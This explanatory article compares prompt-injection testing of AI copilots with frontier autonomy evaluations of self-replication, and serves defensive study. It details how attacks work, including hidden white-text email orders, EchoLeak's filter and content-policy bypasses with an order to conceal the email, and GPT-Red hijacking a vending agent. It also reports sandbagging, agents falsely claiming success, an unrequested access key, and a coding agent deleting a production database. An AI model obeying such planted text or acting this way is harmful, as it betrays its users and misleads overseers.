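# Prompt-injection tests of AI copilots and autonomy evaluations of frontier models: two questions compared

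## What the two kinds of test ask about an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so it can act as well as produce text. Companies sell agents for office work, programming and customer service, and two groups test them for different reasons. Product testers, usually security specialists at the company that builds the agent, want to know whether an outsider can redirect it through an email, a document or a web page, and what harm would follow. Frontier evaluators study the most advanced models to learn whether one could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and computing power, and keep working for long periods without people.

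In both kinds of test, researchers give a model tools and record what happens, so the findings can look alike. But the tests measure different properties, as one example shows.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself, it cannot send an email or open a file. A tool is a function that ordinary software runs when the model writes a request in an agreed format, giving the function's name and then details such as a recipient and a message. The harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. It finds the request in the model's output, carries it out, and adds the result to the model's next input.

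Official definitions are similar. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives it tools, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, adds that an agent makes plans and adapts over several steps, with little or no human oversight.

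Suppose a workplace assistant at an ordinary company can search and send mail, read and edit files on the shared drive, and use stored credentials for the cloud account through which the company rents its servers. An employee asks it to summarise this morning's mail and put any new figures in the budget sheet. The harness gives the model the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request. The model requests a search of the inbox, and the harness runs the search and adds ten emails to the model's input. The model then requests the budget sheet, edits it, writes the summary and stops.

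A chatbot's mistake usually goes no further than a bad sentence on a screen. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that an agent's mistake can change a file or a stored memory, which the agent may read several steps later and act on.

### Why an email can carry orders

After the search, the model's input is one long run of text containing the company's instructions, the employee's request and ten emails, which anyone could have sent. The harness can put labels around the emails, but the labels are text too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model has no internal separation between instructions and the material it is meant to work on. The model only predicts the next token from everything that came before.

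Databases had a similar-looking weakness. An attacker could type a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by fixing the command's structure before inserting the visitor's text, so the database no longer runs that text as a command. This solution needs a formal grammar that defines where the command ends and the data begins. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

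Security researchers call the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's name for it, cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), and gives the example of a scammer who emails hidden instructions to someone whose copilot summarises mail. In a blog post about the paper, Willison (2025) advises anyone building such a product to assume that a person who controls more than a few sentences of the input can obtain any output, including tool calls. The office assistant acts with the employee's access to mail, files and servers, so a stranger with none of that access needs only an email address to send the instructions to.

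### Two tests on one assistant

The product tester tests the version of the assistant that the company plans to ship. She sends the employee a routine email about a supplier's invoice. Near the bottom, she hides an instruction in white text on a white background for the assistant to forward the budget sheet to an outside address. Then, acting as the employee, she asks the assistant for the morning summary and checks the log of sent mail. The attack worked if the assistant sent the budget sheet.

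Published tests follow this pattern but define success more strictly. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest around a simulated email assistant. Contestants wrote the attacking email, while the user's request stayed fixed. At one level, the user asked for a summary of the ten most recent messages, with the contestant's email in the middle. An entry succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the model called the mail-sending tool with exactly the right recipient and content. At the hardest level, the content had to include a profit forecast from a different email in the same mailbox.

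Testers summarise prompt-injection tests as an attack success rate, which means little without its denominator. If a tester makes a thousand attempts on one inbox, the only scenario in the test, and one attempt works, the rate is 0.1% of attempts but 100% of scenarios.

The frontier evaluator tests the model underlying the company's product, not the product itself. The evaluator runs the model in a separate harness, inside a sealed environment with a few machines, no internet access, a mock cloud provider and a budget of play money. The evaluator openly tells the model to obtain a server, set up a working copy of itself there, and report when the copy is running. No third party takes part, and no instructions are hidden in the material the model reads. The attempt succeeds if, at the end, a second machine is running the model and using it to answer questions.

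Unlike the email test, this test depends on where the model's weights are stored. A working copy of a model consists of a copy of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced, and software to run them. In the version of the example used here, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the office assistant sends text to them over the network. With a stolen cloud credential, the model could rent a server but would have no weights to put on it. The evaluator can either place the weights inside the sealed environment, which tests the work of renting and installing, or make the model find a way to take them. The second version adds self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's or operator's systems. Autonomous replication goes further than either version, because the model must obtain the resources, make the copies and keep them running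 without human help.

In both kinds of test, the tester should check the state of the machines rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight when the database contains no reservation. A model can likewise report that it has copied itself when the copy does not run. Anthropic also advises running several trials of each task, since a model's output varies between runs.

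### Robustness, capability, propensity and containment

Robustness is how reliably an agent follows its legitimate instructions while an adversary tries to change them. The tester has evidence of it if she words the planted sentence two hundred different ways and, each time, the assistant delivers the morning summary and the sent-mail log shows only messages the employee requested. Good behaviour in an inbox containing only honest mail is no evidence of robustness, because no adversary is present. Resistance to last year's attacks is weak evidence, because attackers study defences and adapt.

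Capability is what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get it to succeed. Evaluators observe capability when they see the second server up and responding in the sealed environment. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) say roughly that a model can do something if it would usually succeed when it tried, unless conditions were against it.

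The condition "when it tried" makes a failure harder to interpret than a success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A model may fail to set up its copy because it lacks the skill, but it may also fail because the harness cut it off after twenty steps, the prompt didn't explain how the mock cloud provider works, or the model refused because its training discourages such requests. Models can also perform worse in evaluations than in other settings, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sandbagging.

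Autonomy evaluators try to elicit the model's full capability with better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A failure after serious elicitation is much better evidence of inability than a failure on the first attempt. Product testers instead work on improving the attacks and leave the assistant as customers will receive it.

Propensity is how often a model does something when nobody has asked it to. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to reduce the monthly cloud bill, and the inbox contains no planted text. The assistant shuts down some idle servers, but it also creates a new access key that nobody requested and leaves it active. The key is evidence about the assistant's propensity, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many similar requests the assistant handled without doing anything like this. *A Battery for AI Propensity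 Measurement* (2026) distinguishes propensity, which is what a subject tends to do, from capability, which is what it can do.

To measure a tendency, an evaluator has to give the agent a real choice. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which can finish the task. The harmful tool only simulates a dangerous capability, so the agent can choose it whether or not it has the dangerous skill. Choosing it reflects a tendency, because the safe tool would also have worked.

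Containment consists of the permissions, network limits, isolation and monitoring that restrict what an agent can affect. If the cloud provider refuses the assistant's request for a new server because its company-issued credential only allows reading bills, the company has evidence of containment. The provider would have refused a person with the same credential, so the refusal reflects the account's permissions and is not evidence about the model's character. David C relays a simple rule for setting such limits, which is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant would lose access to the cloud account while it handled a stranger's email.

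A single event can bear on several of these properties, which causes much of the confusion. Suppose a log records that the assistant created a server at 10:42. If a planted email contained the instruction to create it, the entry is evidence of weak robustness. If the evaluator requested the server in a sealed environment, the entry is evidence of capability, though only for one early step of replication. If nobody requested it, the entry is evidence about propensity. If the server was created in the company's real account, containment did not stop it, regardless of who wanted it. NIST makes part of this distinction in its list of risks, which separates models that encounter adversarial data from uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat.

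### The model and the configured system

Bullwinkel and colleagues sort the products Microsoft's red team has examined into models, which are typically hosted on a cloud endpoint, and systems, which are copilots, plugins and other applications with models built in. They observe that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the second use carries far more risk.

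The email test's result applies to one particular system, made up of the model, its harness, its filters and the mailbox. If the company removes the assistant's ability to send mail, the assistant can no longer email the budget sheet to anyone, even if the model responds to the planted sentence exactly as before. The frontier evaluator, by contrast, wants to know what the model could do in whatever harness somebody later builds for it.

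The evaluator cannot measure the most a model can do by testing it without a harness, because a model without one takes no actions. As Anthropic puts it, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. (Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for something else, the infrastructure that runs the tasks and grades them.) So the copy test is also a test of a configured system, though the evaluator chooses the configuration to bring out the model's full capability, while the company chooses its own to serve customers.

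Asking a model what it would do is easier than testing it as an agent, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distrust the answer. In their example of the first method, the model reads a short prompt saying that its developer will retire its weights tomorrow and that it has the access to copy itself in secret, then answers whether it would. In the second, an agent receives material it might see in real work: chat about lunch, a fire-safety policy, an email about a model upgrade, a directory of deployment files. The relevant facts are scattered through this material, and nobody presents them as a choice. Because the two cases differ in inputs, available actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing, they doubt that the model's answer in the first predicts its conduct in the second. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) extends the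 doubt to deployed agents, whose safety properties may not carry over from one configuration to another.

For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports record the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the success criteria. It also recommends stating the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

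### From the email test to the risk of losing control

Those assumptions matter most when someone uses a finding from one kind of test to answer a question that belongs to the other. For example, should the assistant's passing or failing the email test change anyone's estimate of the risk that the underlying model comes to operate beyond human control?

Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a related definition, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It finds that many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to this risk.

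The answer is not obvious. An assistant that forwards the budget sheet has obeyed a stranger, which looks like the opposite of escaping everyone's control, but its owner still failed to steer it. An assistant may pass because it was trained well, or because a filter removed the email before the model received it, in which case the result is no evidence about the model.

Probability theory makes the question more exact. Call a model dangerous if it would, in realistic conditions, end up operating beyond human control. Then:

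odds of danger after a failure = odds before × (share of dangerous models that fail ÷ share of other models that fail)

As a hypothetical example, if 60% of dangerous models and 60% of other models fail the email test, the fraction equals one, and a failure should not change anyone's view of whether a model is dangerous. If the shares are 60% and 30%, a failure doubles the odds that it is. For a pass, the same calculation uses the shares that pass. An email test does not measure the true shares. Estimating them requires knowing what makes agents follow planted instructions, and whether the same causes affect a model's ability to sustain itself, its tendency to exceed its authority, or the strength of the limits around it.

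## Prompt injection: whether an outsider can redirect the agent

Researchers first studied prompt injection in chatbots, where the attacker was the user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the work to Perez and Ribeiro, who in 2022 described how a user could type text that made the model carry out a task its developer never intended (goal hijacking) or reveal its hidden instructions (prompt leaking). Both are direct injection, because the attacker types into the product. The employee in the running example would be attempting direct injection if she told the office assistant to ignore the company's rules and list everyone's salary.

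In 2023, Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page. A chatbot that read the page followed them and overrode its own rules. This was indirect injection, the only kind that Microsoft's term XPIA covers. Microsoft also uses the name for a filter, the XPIA classifier, that checks incoming text for planted instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Outlook, Teams and other Office programs.

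OpenAI now publishes separate figures for direct and indirect injection. Only the indirect figure bears on whether a stranger can redirect the assistant.

### One test, from threat model to score

A tester starts with a threat model, a description of what the attacker can and cannot do. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one that fits the office assistant well. The attacker can alter some of what the agent's tools return, such as the text of an email, but not the standing instructions, the user's request, the agent's earlier actions, the model's weights or the software environment. The attacker also knows which defences the agent has, and can try repeatedly while watching what the agent does. Most strangers could not do this against a real company, because nobody outside it sees the assistant's tool calls. The assumption is still useful, because a defence that stops such an attacker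 does not depend on secrecy.

Next, the tester pairs the user's task, here the morning summary and budget update, with the attacker's, which is to send the budget sheet to an outside address. AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent work, supplies tasks of both kinds. Testers can also run its 97 user tasks without an attack, for comparison.

The planted text has to give the model some reason to switch tasks. Work by He and colleagues describes two ways attackers do this. In an email, they can pretend that the user's request is already finished and that the assistant should move on to its next job, or they can present their own request as an item on a to-do list, so that it looks like part of the work under way.

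A static test plants prewritten text once, while an adaptive test uses a second model to rewrite the text after each failure. He et al. used two adaptive methods, each with about 250 tries at every pair of tasks. The first, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, generates several rewrites of each email and drops those that a judging model scores as least promising. The second, a genetic search, breeds rewrites over 31 generations of eight.

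When the run ends, software checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task and whether it finished the user's. The two checks give four possible outcomes:

| | User's task finished | User's task unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's task carried out** | The sheet goes out, and the employee sees a normal summary | The sheet goes out, and the employee gets no summary |
| **Attacker's task not carried out** | The defence worked | The sheet is safe, but the assistant did not do its job |

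In this design, attack success rate is the share of attacked runs that end in the top row, and utility under attack is the share that end in the left column. Benign utility is the share of runs with no attack in which the assistant finishes the user's task.

Testers need the utility figures because refusing is a poor defence against injection. A chatbot can decline a user's harmful request without any loss, but the employee's request is legitimate, and the email with the planted sentence may also contain the invoice figures she needs. An assistant that stopped work at every suspicious email would be useless, even though its attack success rate would be zero.

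Some real defences come close to this. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document it flags. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that, under one attack, an agent behind PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% for an agent that He and colleagues had retrained. PromptGuard blocked slightly more of the attacks. Retraining can also make an agent less useful. After one form of retraining, the small model Llama-3.1-8B finished 15.46% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, down from 40.21%.

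*PISmith* (2026) tested eight defences and concluded that the best available could not both stay useful and resist adaptive attacks. Results from He et al. suggest that this trade-off may not be permanent. With their method, the small model Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86%. In adaptive-attack tests on three models, attackers succeeded on at most 10% of 40 difficult task pairs. However, those were small open models, and the attacking model was also small.

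### EchoLeak: one email past several defences

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They assumed that the attacker was outside the target company and could not query Copilot. Copilot could read every email and file that the victim could, and the attack only required the victim to use Copilot for ordinary work.

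The email first had to pass the XPIA classifier. Reddy and Gujral write that an obvious order to Copilot would have triggered it. The researchers instead worded the email as a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through.

Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about internal matters. Copilot's software looked up relevant emails and documents and added them to the model's input. These included the outsider's email and confidential files, and the model followed the instructions in the email.

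Copilot could not send email on its own, so the planted instructions had it put the stolen text inside a web address in its answer. Any request for that address would deliver the text to whoever ran the server. Microsoft had anticipated such links and used an output filter to remove them, but the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link, and a less common notation got past it.

The theft still depended on the employee clicking the link. The researchers removed that step by having Copilot write the address as the source of an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The browser then blocked the request because the page's content security policy, a list of domains from which the page may load material, did not include the attacker's server. The policy allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so the researchers routed the request through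 Teams.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so nothing in Copilot's answer identified the email as the source of the problem.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production AI system. Researchers used it to demonstrate the flaw, so it is evidence that such a theft was possible, but not of how often thefts happen.

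Only part of the EchoLeak chain involves the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed most of it. The model failed when it followed a stranger's instructions, but the link filter, the chat window and the list of approved domains are ordinary software. If the Teams service had refused to fetch outside addresses, this version of the attack would have needed a click, even if the model had behaved the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who draw eight lessons from Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products, describe red-teaming as going beyond model-level benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole systems.

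Multiplying the failure rates of several defences can overstate the protection they give together, as this case also shows. Aim's researchers found a gap in one defence, kept using it, and went to work on the next. Against an attacker who does that, getting past three filters takes perhaps three times the effort of getting past one. If three filters each stopped 95% of attacks and failed independently, only one attack in 8,000 would pass all three, but that figure applies only to attacks sent at random.

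### GPT-Red: a model trained to attack

Human researchers like Aim's find such attacks slowly. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes a model the company trained to find them automatically. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes how the target responds and tries again.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play reinforcement learning, in which models improve by competing for rewards. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure, such as a successful injection. The defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they gained nothing by refusing to work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks. Each training scenario had its own threat model, which defined what counted as success and what GPT-Red controlled: part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email, or the output of a tool.

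OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defenders. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated injection testing, reports that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it was trained against only one defender.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt an earlier public contest in indirect prompt injection. Human red-teamers and GPT-Red each attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. These are shares of scenarios, not attempts, so they depend on how many attempts each side made. GPT-5.1 was also several versions older than the model OpenAI was releasing that month. The comparison is therefore good evidence that human testing had missed many attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, but not an estimate of how often an attack on a current product succeeds.

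A more realistic trial targeted Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Attacks practised on the copy also worked on the live agent, so an attacker who can build a good imitation of a product can rehearse without alerting anyone. The harm from such an attack depends on the agent's permissions, and Vendy was able to change prices, order stock and cancel orders.

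OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time against Sol.

### Direct and indirect rates for the same models

The 0.05% figure concerns users who try to override the system's instructions. For a stranger's email, the relevant number is the indirect prompt-injection figure, which OpenAI added to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 3 August. In these tests, the attacker controls a single message, and the score is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of times the tester queried the defending model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average scores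 of 3.77% for Sol and, for the two smaller models in the family, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. OpenAI's next system card confirms Sol's 3.77% by listing its earlier robustness as 96.23%.

Sol therefore failed about 75 times as often on indirect attacks as on direct ones. The ratio is only a rough guide because the scenarios differ, but a reader who saw only the direct figure would greatly underestimate how vulnerable the office assistant is to outsiders.

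Indirect prompt injection succeeded least often against Luna, the smallest model. Luna may be better at ignoring planted text, or it may be worse at carrying out the instructions in it. OpenAI observes that a model that does less is harder to attack. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would also have to check whether the model can perform the attacker's task when a legitimate user requests it.

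The next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% robustness to indirect prompt injection, a failure rate of 0.21%. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and tested it with GPT-Red's automated evaluations, so the test favours the defences Astra learned in training.

The figures for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, are less certain because they are second-hand. OpenAI added the model to the Astra card on 22 September and reported substantial improvements over its predecessor in resistance to injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) dates the release to 7 October and, relying on a blog's reading of the card, gives 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. The Luna score would mean a failure rate of 4.20%, worse than GPT-5.6 Luna's 2.94%, which is hard to reconcile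 with OpenAI's statement that both new models improved.

### A hundred emails

TechRepublic cautions that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and are not the chance of a breach in a working product. One reason is that an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

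For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.0377, so one attempt fails with probability 0.9623. A hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.9623¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02, so the attacker has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of at least one success first exceeds 50% at the nineteenth email.

| Model | One attempt | 15 independent attempts | 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 44% | 98% |
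| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 40% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 36% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3% | 19% |

Real attempts are seldom independent. An average of 3.77% could come from many slightly vulnerable scenarios or a few very vulnerable ones. In the extreme case, every attempt would succeed in 3.77% of scenarios and none would succeed in the rest. An attacker who picked one scenario and sent a hundred emails would then succeed 3.77% of the time, the same as with a single email. Variation between scenarios always lowers the chance of at least one success, so 98% is the upper limit for an attacker who draws every email from the same stock and learns nothing between attempts.

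However, an attacker who sees that one phrasing drew a partial response can build on it, as the adaptive methods do, which makes the later emails more dangerous than the earlier ones. Defenders can also adapt, since the company's mail filter may block the sender after the tenth odd message, or the employee may notice that something is wrong.

If an attacker sends one email to each of a hundred companies that use the same assistant with the same settings, the attempts are not independent either, because a phrase that works at one company will probably work at most of them. The attacker is then likely to succeed at almost none of the companies or almost all of them, which an average success rate does not show.

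A tester can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by attacking each scenario repeatedly and counting the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools and tests, did roughly this for OpenAI, with 1,810 attacks selected from its own public contests. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Astra's failure rate was about three times lower than Sol's on this test, compared with about 18 times lower on OpenAI's in-house test. The ratios are not strictly comparable because the two tests measure different things, but the gap is a reason to suspect that part of Astra's improvement is specific to the kind of attacker it trained against.

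### When more attacks make a weaker defence

Developers who retrain a model on successful attacks usually assume that more attacks are better. He et al. tested that assumption in November 2026 with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked the small models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B across 560 pairs of tasks. Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

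The researchers then retrained each model on each tool's collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to copy the actions it had taken when no attack was present. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. This gave four comparisons between the larger collection and the smaller one. The researchers scored each retrained model on 40 AgentDojo task pairs against three attack methods that neither collection contained, and kept the worst of the three results.

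| Model and training | Hijacked after RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Hijacked after PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Two of those differences are only one or two tasks, which chance could easily produce, and even the gap of eight tasks could be partly luck. Help Net Security notes that the researchers chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen model. The results undermine the common assumption that a larger collection must be better, but they do not establish that larger collections are worse.

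He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending the user's task is finished, it earns the same reward for using it again on the next task. Both tools include a bonus for variety, but it measures variety in wording rather than in tricks. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could earn the bonus by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

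To check, the researchers had a language model name the technique behind each successful attack, and grouped the techniques into a dictionary. They then scored how well the dictionary explained attacks from a source the tools had never seen, on a scale from 0 to 1. With RL-Hammer, the score levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama, however many more attacks it collected. When the researchers rewarded their own tool for using techniques not yet in the dictionary, the scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. These scores support the explanation but don't prove it, because a language model did the grading and nobody has yet compared its grades with human judgement.

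*AutoPI* cites a similar result from other work. When researchers added automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Customers therefore learn little when a company advertises how many successful attacks it has trained against, unless it also says how many distinct techniques those attacks use.

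### What a low rate on a fixed set of attacks establishes

An attacker needs only one technique that works. As *AutoPI* points out, a benchmark's attack success rate is an average over the techniques the benchmark includes, so the rate cannot reveal a weakness to a technique the benchmark omits.

OpenAI's older tests show how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. One set, called Connectors, planted instructions in the output of tools such as mail and file services. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, GPT-5.1 resists 64.9% of these attacks and GPT-5.5 resists all of them, to the precision reported. Yet OpenAI says GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since retired the Connectors test because recent models no longer fail it.

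The perfect score still showed that GPT-5.5, in that harness, resisted attacks of a kind that had worked on its predecessors. A product team can run a fixed set after every update to check whether an old weakness has returned, and can compare two versions fairly because both face the same text. For the office assistant, a low attack success rate on such a set would mean that attackers who reuse what they find online would rarely succeed. It would not measure how well the assistant resists a new email written by someone who has studied it.

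Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and read new mail without waiting for a request. Its testers gave dots 100 simulated inboxes of 500 emails each, with 166 attacks by a version of GPT-Red in every inbox. OpenAI reports that none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. If the emails were independent samples, the standard 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.02% per email. But emails in one inbox share an agent and a history. If only the inboxes are independent, the limit is about 3% of inboxes. Both limits apply only to attacks like those GPT-Red wrote.

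OpenAI also ran an adaptive version, in which GPT-Red refined one email using feedback from the agent's replies and tool calls. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

Human red-teamers tested dots across email, calendars and shopping, posing as coworkers, marketplace websites and other automated agents. Most of their attempts failed, including every attempt to send data from a company address to a private one. But the tests exposed problems in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked the user for confirmation, and OpenAI rewrote the confirmation rules in response. It launched the product with some known vulnerabilities unfixed, reasoning that exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several applications.

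## Tool misuse: how much a redirected agent can do

An injection changes what an agent tries to do, and the agent's tools determine how much harm follows. Tool misuse is a harmful action that an agent takes through a tool its owner legitimately gave it. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, lists injection and misuse separately in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes goal hijack as malicious content altering an agent's objectives. Tool misuse can result from poisoned inputs, but also from ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges, neither of which requires an attacker.

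Prompt injection and tool misuse can each happen without the other. If a planted email makes the office assistant leave a rival's quote out of the morning summary, the injection has worked, but the assistant has not misused a tool. In 2025, a coding assistant from Replit, a programming platform, misused its tools without an injection. It deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* takes the case from OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a 2026 review of agent incidents, and notes that no attacker was involved. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls this kind of failure harmful misoperation.

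### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about the problem behind attacker-driven misuse long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

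Hardy looks for someone to blame and finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to state which one it was using. Engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is to replace file names with a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer could then pass the compiler only permissions he already had. (Hardy calls the token a capability, which is unrelated to capability in the sense of what a model can do.)

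Like the compiler, the office assistant can be misdirected, because it acts with the employee's access while reading text from strangers. It is worse off in one respect, because the customer could give the compiler only a file name, while a stranger can email the assistant any request. The model cannot reliably keep the two sources of authority apart, so the harness or the cloud account has to do it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

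### One injection under two permission settings

Suppose a planted email tells the assistant to create an administrator key for the company's cloud account and send it to an outside address, and the model follows these instructions every time.

In the first setting, the assistant can only read mail. The model's call to create a key fails because the harness has no tool for it. In the second, the assistant has full cloud credentials and can send mail. The same call produces a working key, which the stranger can use to copy the company's data, delete its backups or rent servers at its expense. Closing the assistant does not stop this, because the stranger can use the key without it.

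The email and the model are the same in both settings. A tester who counts how often the model requests the key gets 100% in both, but one who counts how often the key reaches the stranger gets 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

Read-only access still carries some risk. The assistant could mislead the employee about what her mail says, and it can leak data even if it cannot send email, as in EchoLeak. A company that wants to know what an injected assistant can do has to look for every way data can get out, including those that nobody listed as a tool.

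More permissions can also cancel out a large improvement in the model. The expected loss from one injection attempt is roughly the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. GPT-6 Astra failed OpenAI's indirect-injection test about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company switched from Sol to Astra but also gave the assistant credentials that let a successful attack do 100 times as much damage, its expected loss per attempt would rise more than fivefold.

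### What a year of testing deployed agents found

Microsoft's red team published its first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises it after twelve months of tests on deployed agents and adds seven categories:

| New category | What goes wrong |
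|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party plugin, prompt template or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any malicious code |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and a coordinating agent does not check |
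| Computer-use visual attack | An agent that works through a screen picks up instructions that a person would not notice |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps, none of which looks wrong by itself |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious tool server exploits the trust built into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting models to tools |
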